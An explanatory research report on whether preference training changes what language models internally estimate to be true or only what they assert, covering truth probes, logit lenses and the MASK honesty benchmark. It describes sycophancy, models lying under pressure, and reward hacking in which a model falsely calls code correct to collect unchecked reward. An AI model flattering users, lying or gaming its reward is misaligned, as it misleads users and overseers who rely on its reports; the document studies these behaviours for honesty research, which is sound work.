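# Does preference training change what language models believe, or only what they say?

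## What does it mean for a language model to believe one thing and say another?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text and computes what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any passage in the manner of the writing it learned from, whether the passage is sound or nonsense. Developers then train the base model further, in a stage called post-training, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and writes in a way people like. In much of post-training, people, or programs that stand in for them, compare answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

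People usually prefer accurate replies, but they may also prefer a reply just because it agrees with them or sounds confident. Training on such preferences can therefore teach a model to say false things. Researchers call one form of this sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy.

When preference training leads a model to say something false, the computation behind the answer may still carry information that the statement is false, or the training may have altered that information too. The difference matters for repair. If the information survives, an engineer could try to read it out or bring the answers back into line with it. If it is gone, somebody has to teach the model the fact again.

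### Layers, activations and weights

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how a language model works. The model splits a text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of computations called layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each token's list separately. The model predicts the next token using only the last token's list after the final layer, so any information that affects the prediction has to reach that list. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". To write a longer text, the model picks a probable token, appends it and runs again.

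A model's activations are the lists of numbers that flow through its layers, and they exist only while the model processes a particular text. Its weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training changes the weights, which otherwise stay the same from one conversation to the next. A user's message therefore affects only the activations, while training affects the activations that every later message produces by changing the weights.

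### The kinds of training

The base model learns only by predicting text. Developers give it the opening of a passage, it predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller set of texts that developers have chosen or written, typically prompts paired with the answers they want. The model learns to make each demonstrated answer more probable, token by token, whether or not that answer is correct. This stage does not involve comparing one answer with another.

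Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using ratings of whole answers. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training gradually makes highly rated answers more likely. Since people cannot rate millions of answers, developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions for most of the feedback. Herrmann and Levinstein write that such methods make models more conversational and better at "telling users what they want to hear".

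Direct preference optimization (DPO) does a similar job with neither the second model nor any freshly generated answers. Its data are triples: a prompt, an answer y⁺ that somebody preferred and an answer y⁻ that they rejected. The algorithm compares the model π with an unchanged copy of its starting point, π_ref, and adjusts the weights to reduce

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] ),

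where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how firmly the training holds the model near its starting point. In words: make the preferred answer gain more probability than the rejected one, relative to where each began. Truth enters the formula only if it entered the choice between y⁺ and y⁻.

Preference training (RLHF and DPO) is not just a noisy form of training toward truth. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) put models through supervised fine-tuning followed by either RLHF or DPO, then tested them on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 handwritten questions. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the models and both algorithms. Most of the fall came from the supervised step, however, so the result doesn't show that training for approval in particular is to blame. The test also measures only answers, and a model can pick the wrong option either because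 it has lost the fact or because it has learned to pick differently.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning replaces the human rater with a program that runs the code or compares the final number with a reference answer, and rewards the model accordingly. This should often be safer for truth than relying on human approval, but a check can cover some claims and miss others. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) ask a model whether a Python function is correct. They train it with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to one prompt (eight, in their runs) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A test can confirm the verdict "buggy" if the model supplies an input on which the function fails, but no test can confirm "correct". Suppose the reward is 1 for a working counterexample and 1 for the unchecked verdict "correct". One of their models, a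 version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion weights, produced a working counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts before this training. On a buggy program, an honest attempt would then receive an average reward of 0.735, while the false verdict "correct" would always receive 1.

### Does the word "belief" apply?

According to one argument in philosophy, post-training can give a model beliefs it previously lacked. On this account, a belief is a state that represents the world and has truth as its standard of correctness, so a false belief is a failure *as a belief*. Training on text prediction sets no such standard. When the next line of a document is false, a base model's internal states work correctly if they lead it to predict that line. Training for truthfulness selects internal states for their contribution to true answers, so truth becomes part of their function and they become beliefs. Preference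 training that rewards truthful answers would be one way to do this. A model could also gain beliefs through a camera that connects it to the world, or through pretraining on texts its developers chose *because* they were true. Texts that merely happened to be true would not suffice, because the argument depends on what a state is supposed to do.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing feedback signals. Pre-training measures the gap between the predicted token and the actual one, whereas in RLHF raters mark an answer down for being unhelpful or untrue, which can give the model truth-tracking tasks that it lacked before. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) denies that fine-tuning makes any such difference, arguing that models learn to predict tokens throughout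 training, so any beliefs they had would be about token statistics. This describes supervised fine-tuning fairly well but fits RLHF poorly, because RLHF gives feedback on a complete answer the model wrote, and no dataset contains a "right" next token for it to match.

Herrmann and Levinstein object to an inference that both camps make, from what the training rewards to what the model's states are. A system can track the truth as a means to some other end. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still keep track of where the food is. Similarly, a program trained only to predict text may predict it better by registering which statements are true. Their earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), makes the same point and concludes that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They would look for an internal tag that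 marks statements as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and that the model uses along with other information to determine its output. If base models already have such a tag, training toward truth did not create it.

A defender of the argument can reply that tracking the truth is different from having truth as a standard of correctness. The dispute is then partly about which states to call beliefs. A more serious problem for the argument is that human raters reward what they take to be true. If training instils that standard, the states it produces are correct when they match the raters' opinion, and sycophancy would count as their proper functioning.

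Another view of belief requires no standard of truth. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes the interpretationist position, in which a system has a belief if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a pragmatic version of the same idea. On this view, a base model could have beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicted its actions well enough.

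We can study whether preference training changes what language models believe without first settling the philosophical debate about belief. We only need something measurable that training could change or leave unchanged. This report uses the term "internal estimate" for how likely a statement is to be true according to a model's internal state, as measured by some instrument. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious or that the estimate counts as a belief.

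### Sincere errors and insincere statements

An assertion is what a model's output presents as true. Once we separate assertions from internal estimates, we can distinguish two ways a model can give the same false answer. For example, the Great Wall of China is not visible to the naked eye from the Moon. If a model asserts that it is, and its internal estimate also favours that claim, the model has made a sincere error. If its internal estimate goes against the claim, the assertion is insincere.

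*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the distinction with two causal models, one of the world and one of the agent's picture of the world. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the first and *honest* if it reports the value that the second makes most probable. An honest answer can therefore be false, and a dishonest one can be true by luck, as when a language model with a mistaken belief repeats a user's correct opinion to please them. An agent can always be honest, but it may lack the knowledge to be truthful. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) likewise scores a language model's honesty separately from its accuracy.

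### Four ways to start saying "true"

A small calculation shows how many different changes can lie behind one new false answer. Suppose a model says "true" when

a·t + c·u + d > 0

and says "false" otherwise. Here t is the internal estimate, positive when it favours the statement and negative when it goes against it. The cue u is 1 when something in the conversation shows that the user wants to hear "true" and 0 when nothing does. The number a sets how much the estimate counts toward the answer, c sets how much the user's wish counts, and d is a constant lean toward one answer. The numbers a, c and d make up the reporting rule, the part of the computation that turns estimates and other cues into assertions.

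For the Great Wall, suppose t = −2, a log-odds value equivalent to a probability of about 12%. Suppose also that a = 1, c = 0.5 and d = 0, and that the user wants the statement to be true, so u = 1. The sum is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, and the model answers "false". Without the cue, the sum is −2 and the answer is still "false". Now suppose training changes one thing at a time.

| What training changed | With the user's cue | Without it |
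|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, "false" | −2, "false" |
| Flattery: c rises to 3 | −2 + 3 = +1, "true" | −2, "false" |
| Indifference: a falls to 0.2 | −0.4 + 0.5 = +0.1, "true" | −0.4, "false" |
| Moved estimate: t becomes +1 everywhere | 1 + 0.5 = +1.5, "true" | +1, "true" |
| Cue-dependent estimate: t becomes +1 only when the cue is present | 1 + 0.5 = +1.5, "true" | −2, "false" |

All four changes make the model tell this user that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Only the change to the model's estimate is immediately apparent, because it makes the model tell everyone the same thing.

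Flattery and the cue-dependent estimate cannot be told apart from these answers, because in both cases the model agrees with a user who wants agreement and answers a neutral questioner correctly. The flattering model has t = −2 when it says "true", so its statement is insincere. Under the cue-dependent estimate, t is +1 when the model says "true", so the error is sincere, though it is odd to call an error sincere when it depends on who is asking. The cue-dependent case is plausible. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that changing the context easily modifies a language model's beliefs, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Some dependence on the user is even reasonable, since a person's saying something is often evidence for it, though their wanting it to be true is not.

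If a model gives a false answer to flatter the user, an engineer trying to fix it at that moment would find a correct estimate inside the model to work with. If a cue has changed the estimate itself, the engineer would find a wrong one until the cue was removed. Researchers can't tell which case holds from the answers alone, so they use tools such as truth probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations.

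Indifference produces the same pattern of answers as flattery because, with d at zero, the answer depends only on the ratio of c to a, which is 2.5 for indifference and 3 for flattery. A neutral questioner still gets the answer "false", but the sum behind it has shrunk from −2 to −0.4. If the sum determines the odds of saying "true", the chance of a wrong answer to a neutral question has risen from 12% to 40%. Indifference therefore makes a model unreliable with everyone, while flattery does so only with people who want a particular answer. The Bullshit Index attempts to measure something close to this.

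### Which change should training produce?

There is a decent argument that preference training should change the reporting rule and leave the estimates alone. The reward depends only on outputs. Friedl and colleagues point out that developers cannot directly reward a model for its beliefs, because they have no direct access to them. This alone does not show which change training will make, since all four changes in the table earn the same reward for the same answer. But a model uses the same fact in many tasks. *The MASK Benchmark* cites the finding that once a model has encoded a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, it recalls and uses that fact across prompts. A change in the estimate would therefore spoil answers about travel, maps and French history, many of which earn reward elsewhere in training, while a change in the weight given to the user's wish would spoil no answers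 in conversations where the user has no such wish.

Friedl and colleagues prove that a "robustly capable" agent, meaning one that behaves optimally under every change in its surroundings, ends up giving the answers its evaluator would call correct instead of its own best guess, provided the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn. Their example is an agent trained to label code as correct or faulty based on a human engineer's judgment. Even if the engineer's labels are flawless in training, the agent may have learned either to judge the code or to predict the engineer, and the difference shows only later, on bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. They build on an earlier result that a robustly capable agent must have learned how its environment really works. Together, the two results describe a pure form of flattery, in which the agent has an accurate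 picture of the world but reports the evaluator's opinion. No actual language model is optimal under every change, though, and the theorem doesn't establish what a merely good one does to its estimates.

The small model suggests a further reason, which depends on how updates accumulate. Gradient training moves each adjustable number in proportion to its effect on the rewarded sum. For the Great Wall with the user's cue, those effects are t = −2 for a, u = 1 for c, a = 1 for t, and 1 for d. A step of 0.3 times each gives a = 0.4, c = 0.8, t = −1.7 and d = 0.3. The new sum is −0.68 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.42, so the model answers "true", although its estimate t is still firmly negative. As training continues on other subjects, every conversation in which a user wants "true" and a rater rewards it raises c again, but only conversations about the Wall change the estimate about the Wall. Bottman and Oblomkov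 show that in GRPO the pressure on a question is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the chance that the model gives one of the two verdicts, so the pressure fades as the answers become unanimous. If a growing c makes them unanimous first, the pressure on t ends before t has moved far.

In a real model, a, c, d and t can't be adjusted independently, although the discussion so far has assumed they can. Each depends on billions of weights, many of the same weights affect several of them, and a training step can change both what the model knows and what it reports. Bottman and Oblomkov's algorithm updates every weight, and they show that, to first order, an update on one question shifts the answers to all others by an amount that depends on how far the two questions' gradients overlap. They observed this when they rewarded an honest attempt at finding a bug three times as much as the unchecked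 verdict "correct". Two small code models, the 3-billion-weight Qwen coder and Phi-3.5-mini, then called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, so rewarding honesty about buggy programs had also changed their answers about correct ones.

That spillover was from some answers to others, which is weaker evidence than a spillover from answers to the model's estimates would be. In another task from the same paper, a probe fitted before the training could still detect the truth after the model's honesty had dropped sharply. So shared weights make damage to the estimates possible but not certain.

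The case that training leaves estimates untouched is much weaker when the training rewards a false answer and no user's wish is involved. In the small model, u is then 0, so training doesn't change c and can only change a, d and t. But a and d affect every statement, so changing them enough to flip the answer about the Great Wall would also spoil thousands of other answers that the training rewards. Only a change in that statement's t would flip its answer and leave the rest alone. A real reporting rule is more flexible, because it could learn to say "true" whenever the Great Wall comes up. To tell that from a changed estimate, one would have to ask about neighbouring facts, such as how wide the Wall is and what an astronaut on the Moon can see, and check whether those answers have changed to match.

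## How is a model's internal estimate of truth measured?

Researchers build a truth probe by training a small classifier to separate true statements from false ones using only a model's activations. This training does not change the model's weights.

### Building a truth probe

Researchers start with statements that are indisputably true or false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. Researchers run every sentence through the model and record the activation at one layer and one token, usually the last, because only the activation there can reflect the whole sentence. They set some sentences aside for testing, 478 in that paper.

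The simplest probe takes the average activation of the true statements, μ_T, and of the false ones, μ_F, and scores a new activation h by

s(h) = w · h, with w = μ_T − μ_F.

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The list w is the truth direction, and a statement scores higher the further its activation lies along that direction. Turning scores into verdicts requires a cutoff, and a natural choice is the score halfway between the two averages. Poulis and colleagues use a slightly different method, logistic regression. They subtract μ, the average of all the training activations, from each activation h and search for the w that makes σ(w · (h − μ)) match the labels as closely as possible, where σ is the squeezing function from the DPO formula.

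Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of several thousand. Three true statements have activations (3, 2), (4, 4) and (5, 3), and three false ones have (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The averages are (4, 3) and (2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives w = (2, 1). Each statement's score is the dot product of its activation with w. The true statements score 8, 12 and 13, the false ones score 4, 5 and 9, and the cutoff halfway between the two average scores is 8.5. The probe classifies four of the six correctly and misclassifies the true statement at 8 and the false one at 9.

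Researchers often report a different figure, the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Here the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The exception is the pair in which the true statement scores 8 and the false one scores 9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

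### Frozen and refit probes

Suppose further training changes the model's activations for these six statements. A frozen probe keeps the direction and cutoff it had before that training. For a refit probe, the researcher fits a new direction and cutoff to the trained model's activations. The table shows the results of two invented changes. The shift adds 3 to the first number of every activation. The quarter turn rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

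| | Before training | After the shift | After the quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scores, true statements | 8, 12, 13 | 14, 18, 19 | −1, −4, −1 |
| Frozen scores, false statements | 4, 5, 9 | 10, 11, 15 | −3, 0, −3 |
| Frozen AUROC | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Frozen accuracy at the cutoff 8.5 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Refit AUROC | | 0.89 | 0.89 |

After the shift, the frozen probe ranks the statements just as it did before, but every score is now above 8.5, so it labels all six true. Bottman and Oblomkov found this pattern in a real model with 3 billion weights. They trained it on logic puzzles and rewarded it for claiming, without proof, that a conclusion followed from the given facts. A frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99, but at its old cutoff it mislabelled between 55% and 98% of the puzzles whose conclusion did not follow.

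A high AUROC shows that the activations still rank true statements above false ones, but it doesn't show that the model's estimates are intact. Low accuracy doesn't show that they have collapsed, either. If the later layers still use these activations as they did before training, the rest of the computation now treats every statement as more likely to be true. If training moved the later layers' threshold by the same amount, the shift makes no difference.

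A stable AUROC shows only that a model's estimates are unchanged on average. Suppose a probe ranks perfectly and training then lifts one false statement in a hundred above all the true ones. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0.99, which most people would call unchanged. If training rewarded falsehood on that kind of statement, the average hides the damage. A test for changed estimates therefore has to include the statements the training was about.

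After the quarter turn, the frozen probe's AUROC drops to slightly worse than guessing, while a refit probe, whose direction is now (−1, 2), does as well as the original. The information has moved to a new direction. The frozen probe therefore tests whether the model still separates true from false along the original direction, while the refit probe tests whether it does so along any direction that a probe of this kind can find.

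Researchers have seen mixtures of these changes in probes for things other than truth. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, trained probes to recover which item a passage had paired with which name. During GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refit probe reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and rotation accounted for only about half of that drift. Under one training objective in the same paper, even freshly retrained probes lost accuracy, so the information itself seems to have been lost.

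Frozen probes sometimes fail because of superficial changes to the prompt, such as its length. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on F1 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) with the prompts it was built on, and between 0.16 and 0.73 after the prompts were tuned for the task. Padding the original prompts to the same length hurt the probe similarly, so much of the drop may not reflect anything learned in tuning. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) offers one safeguard. It fits a belief probe on the unmodified model and tabulates the probe's drift on every fine-tuned version under several system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

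Refit probes have the opposite weakness. Because they are trained on the labels again, they may use some other feature that happens to separate the test statements, and their success doesn't show that the rest of the model now uses that feature. Even if both probes fail, the information may still be there. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, from activations partway through their written reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens did hardly better than chance, but probes that pooled information across many tokens succeeded.

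### Reading the answer as it forms

Another way to look inside needs no truth labels. To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final activation by a matrix W_U that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax( W_U · LN(h_ℓ) ),

where LN is a rescaling that the model performs anyway and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, lists the logit lens as the tool for finding where in the model's depth a prediction forms. Ask a model whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the lens gives a probability for "true" and "false" at every layer. If "false" leads through the middle layers and "true" overtakes it near the end, something late in the computation has turned the answer round.

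Early layers often use a format that W_U doesn't fit. The tuned lens corrects for this by replacing h_ℓ with A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ, where A_ℓ and b_ℓ are fitted to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's own final output. This makes it awkward for measuring an internal estimate of truth, because if preference training has taught the model to give a false answer, the lens learns to predict that answer as early as it can. Both lenses track what the model is going to say, so they can miss an estimate that it never expresses. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* adds that such readouts measure the information available at a layer and do not identify the computation that the model's own output step performs.

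The measure of belief that takes the least compute uses only the final layer. A researcher writes a question with lettered options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and compares the probabilities the model gives each letter as the next token. If "A" gets 0.45 and "B" gets 0.15, the model's confidence in A, counting only those two tokens, is 0.45/0.60, or 75%. Unlike the answer alone, this distinguishes a model that barely prefers A from one that is nearly certain.

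But a first-token probability is still an output, so it already reflects the reporting rule. In the Great Wall example, the flattering model's sum comes to +1 with a user who wants to hear "true". The first-token probability of "true" is then 73%, although the internal estimate is still 12%. Anyone who took the 73% for the model's belief would wrongly conclude that preference training had changed its view of the Wall. Asking neutrally removes the effect of flattery but not that of indifference, so tests that rely on behaviour alone have to vary the situation in other ways too.

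### What a probe may find instead of truth

Supervised probes avoid the reporting rule, but the feature they find may not be truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested an existing method, which uses small neural networks as probes, on the base model LLaMA 30b. After training on statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and other subjects, the probes classified unseen statements about scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of those statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. When they added the original scientific statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated statements still reached only 53% to 60%.

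They argue that the probes had learned something that coincides with truth in the training set, and that careful data collection can't fully fix this. Researchers can only use statements with undisputed labels, and true statements of this kind also tend to be widely believed, easy to look up, and acceptable to say, so a probe that detects any of these properties would score well.

A probe meant to detect truth may instead detect whether most people would accept a statement. This is a serious problem for studying preference training, because such a probe could keep a perfect AUROC throughout training on human approval and show nothing about the model's grasp of what is true. Only statements on which truth and popular opinion differ, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, can distinguish these possibilities.

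Unsupervised probes promise a way round the labels. In contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed, the researcher pairs each statement x⁺ with its negation x⁻ and trains a probe p to make this quantity small on average:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{ p(x⁺), p(x⁻) }².

The first term of the loss penalizes a probe whose two probabilities do not add up to 1, and the second keeps it from outputting 0.5 every time. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe toward extreme values regardless of the model's actual confidence, so its output is at best a yes or a no.

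Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for LLaMA 30b using simple sentences and their negations. Near the end of the model, the probe reduced the quantity it was trained to minimize to 0.003, almost perfect by that measure, but it was right about only 57% of the statements. It had learned to detect the word "not", and its average output was 0.99 for sentences without a negation and 0.01 for sentences with one. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that normalizing the data more carefully might prevent this particular failure. But the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its opposite also add up to 1, so consistency alone can't single out truth.

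Poulis and colleagues show that some of the trouble probes have with negation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a linear probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward. On negated sentences, the same probe had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it scored the false sentence above the true one in almost every pair. In the middle layers it began to handle both kinds. The early layers appear to encode mainly whether the city and country match, or something close to that, before the model has combined this with the "not".

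This can't be the whole explanation of the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann took activations from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model. The models also differ in age and training, and one team used neural networks while the other used linear probes. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

Probes had other limits even in the layers where they worked well. A probe trained on sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the same kind of sentence with five cities. A probe trained on the five-city sentences reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about whether those sentences were true. Probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence made the truth direction almost perpendicular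 to the one for the bare sentence in the early and middle layers. This matters for comparisons before and after training because a base model usually receives plain text and a post-trained model a chat format. Using each model's customary format therefore changes the probe's input along with the training.

Poulis and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion weights and read their activations only at the final token. Larger models or other ways of reading the activations may do better.

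### When a probe contradicts the answer

One might infer that a model is lying when it asserts a statement that a working probe classifies as false. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this inference on two early base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It compared the answers from each model's output probabilities with those from a linear probe on the last layer, then sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe each were.

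They distinguish three patterns. In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others. In "deception" (their quotation marks), the probe is confidently right while the answer is confidently wrong, but they add that even this is not enough to show an intention to mislead.

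In most disagreements between the probe and the model's answers, at least one of the two was uncertain. On a set of science questions, GPT-J's probe was right 88.6% of the time and the model's own answers 84.1%. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so each had information the other lacked. Deception-like cases were common only on CREAK, a collection of true and false assertions written by crowdworkers. There the probe also made many confident errors, and the models' own answers were right 50% to 51% of the time, about chance. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format and suspect that a better one would change the CREAK results substantially. If a model can't handle the format, its wrong answers will look like deception whenever the probe is right.

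A probe also has an advantage because it is trained on labelled examples and the model's answers are not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on a third dataset. Both models were base models, so the gap between probe and answer existed before any preference training. Attributing the gap to preference training requires showing that the gap grew during that training.

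Ravulapalli and Chadha raise a further difficulty with a small constructed case. The right answer is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and it gives answer 1 a score of −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. Answer 0 always scores higher, so the model is wrong half the time, and a probe that detects the right answer is right every time the model is wrong. But the same information also reaches the model's output, where the probability of "1" is 27% when 1 is right and 12% when 0 is right.

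They looked for the same thing in a real base model, Pythia-1.4B, by training one classifier on its final internal state and another on its output scores for the candidate answers. On the 193 test questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the first classifier did not do detectably better than the second. Both had few training examples, so the test could have missed a modest advantage, but this is the right comparison to make before claiming that a model's internal state contains more information about the truth than its outputs do.

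### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein drew on these failures to propose four criteria for when an internal state should count as something like a belief. Each criterion is a matter of degree. Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly correct on questions we would expect the model to get right. Coherence requires that rewording a sentence doesn't change the reading, that a statement and its negation get opposite readings, and that the method works on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Uniformity requires the same method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Finally, use requires the model to draw on the state when it generates text.

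Testing whether a model uses an internal estimate of truth requires altering that estimate and observing the effect. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered activations along a suspected truth direction and checked whether the model's verdicts on statements changed. In Herrmann and Levinstein's own example, researchers would push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and see whether the model then recommends taking a newspaper into the rain. This test is stronger because the model has to apply the fact without being asked about it.

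In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models on all four criteria, using linear probes on both the activations that pass between layers and single attention heads, the units that carry out a layer's attention. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' later behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Directions stayed consistent across subjects when the probes were trained on diverse data, which fits the failures of narrowly trained probes that Poulis and colleagues found. Single heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role a state plays.

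Their evidence supports the view that a probe can find something the model's behaviour depends on. It does not show that the model normally relies on that direction, since a large enough push along it might change the output by a route the model seldom uses. Controls make such evidence stronger. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, a push toward the probe's answer corrected 174 of Pythia-1.4B's 271 errors, while an equal push in a random direction corrected 21. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also includes a control, comparing the effect of steering in one set of cases with its effect in another.

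None of the four criteria concerns change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring a model's beliefs to stay stable while training alters its weights, but hesitate, partly because methods for comparing probes across time were still immature. Using a frozen probe requires a similar assumption, that the state it read before training still plays the same role afterwards. Researchers can check this by repeating the use test on the trained model. If pushing the model's activations along the old direction no longer changes its answers, a high AUROC from the frozen probe shows only that the model still carries the information, and something else may now determine what it says.

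## Which behavioural tests separate belief from assertion?

Behavioural tests need only a model's answers, whereas truth probes need its activations, which outsiders can't obtain for most commercial models because the developers keep the weights private. Behavioural tests can separate belief from assertion because an internal estimate can affect every answer that depends on the fact, while a learned assertion may affect little beyond the answers that training rewarded. For example, if training has changed only a model's answers about the Great Wall, its answers to related questions may still reflect the old estimate.

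Researchers use four methods to look for mismatches between what a model believes and what it says. They repeat the question without the incentive to give a particular answer, ask for something that follows from the claim, argue against the claim, or examine the model's choices and probabilities instead of its statements.

### Asking again without the pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* takes the first approach in 1,500 cases, 1,000 of them public. Each case concerns a question with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A hand-written prompt gives the model a reason to answer incorrectly, for example by asking it to continue a draft that already contains the falsehood.

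In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two questions about related details. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having "no belief" and cannot be scored as lying. One group of cases skips this step because the prompt supplies the facts. A second language model translates every answer into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not that belief is correct. Evasive answers do not count as lies.

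Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases, although its belief was correct in 78.6%. The labels are decent but imperfect, matching the researchers' own in 86.4% of a sample of 150. When a follow-up question took GPT-4o out of its role and invited it to admit a lie, its reply matched the label 83.6% of the time, excluding evasions.

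Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The correlation with honesty is negative partly because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict. The version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights lied in only 13.1% of cases, but its accuracy was 23.0%. The correlation with honesty weakened when the researchers left out cases without a belief. It disappeared when they also ran every pressure prompt ten times and counted a case as lying if any of the ten answers was a lie.

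Scores published since then are hard to compare. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an honesty score of 53.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. In the original results, the same model was explicitly honest in 24.7% of cases and lied in 44.9%, so the newer score probably counts evasions as honest. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses a stricter normalized score, on which Meta's coding model got around 45%, similar to most of the models compared with it, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 88.3%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes another study modelled on MASK, which found that about 83% yielded to pressure and that stronger reasoning did not guarantee honesty. The large gaps between models of similar ability suggest that developers' training choices matter a great deal. But MASK's own results cover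 only chat and reasoning models, so they include no measurement from before post-training for comparison.

MASK compares what a model asserts under pressure with what it asserts without pressure, and treats the second as its belief. If preference training had taught a model to repeat a falsehood to everyone, the model would give the same wrong answer both times and score as honest but mistaken. MASK also can't distinguish a model that flatters the user from one whose estimate actually changes under pressure, because it measures belief only after removing the pressure. It excludes prompts that claim new evidence, which helps, but a role or a goal in the prompt might also shift the estimate.

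A model's view can vary between conversations even without pressure. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A neutral question in a fresh conversation may therefore elicit a different view from the one the model reached under pressure.

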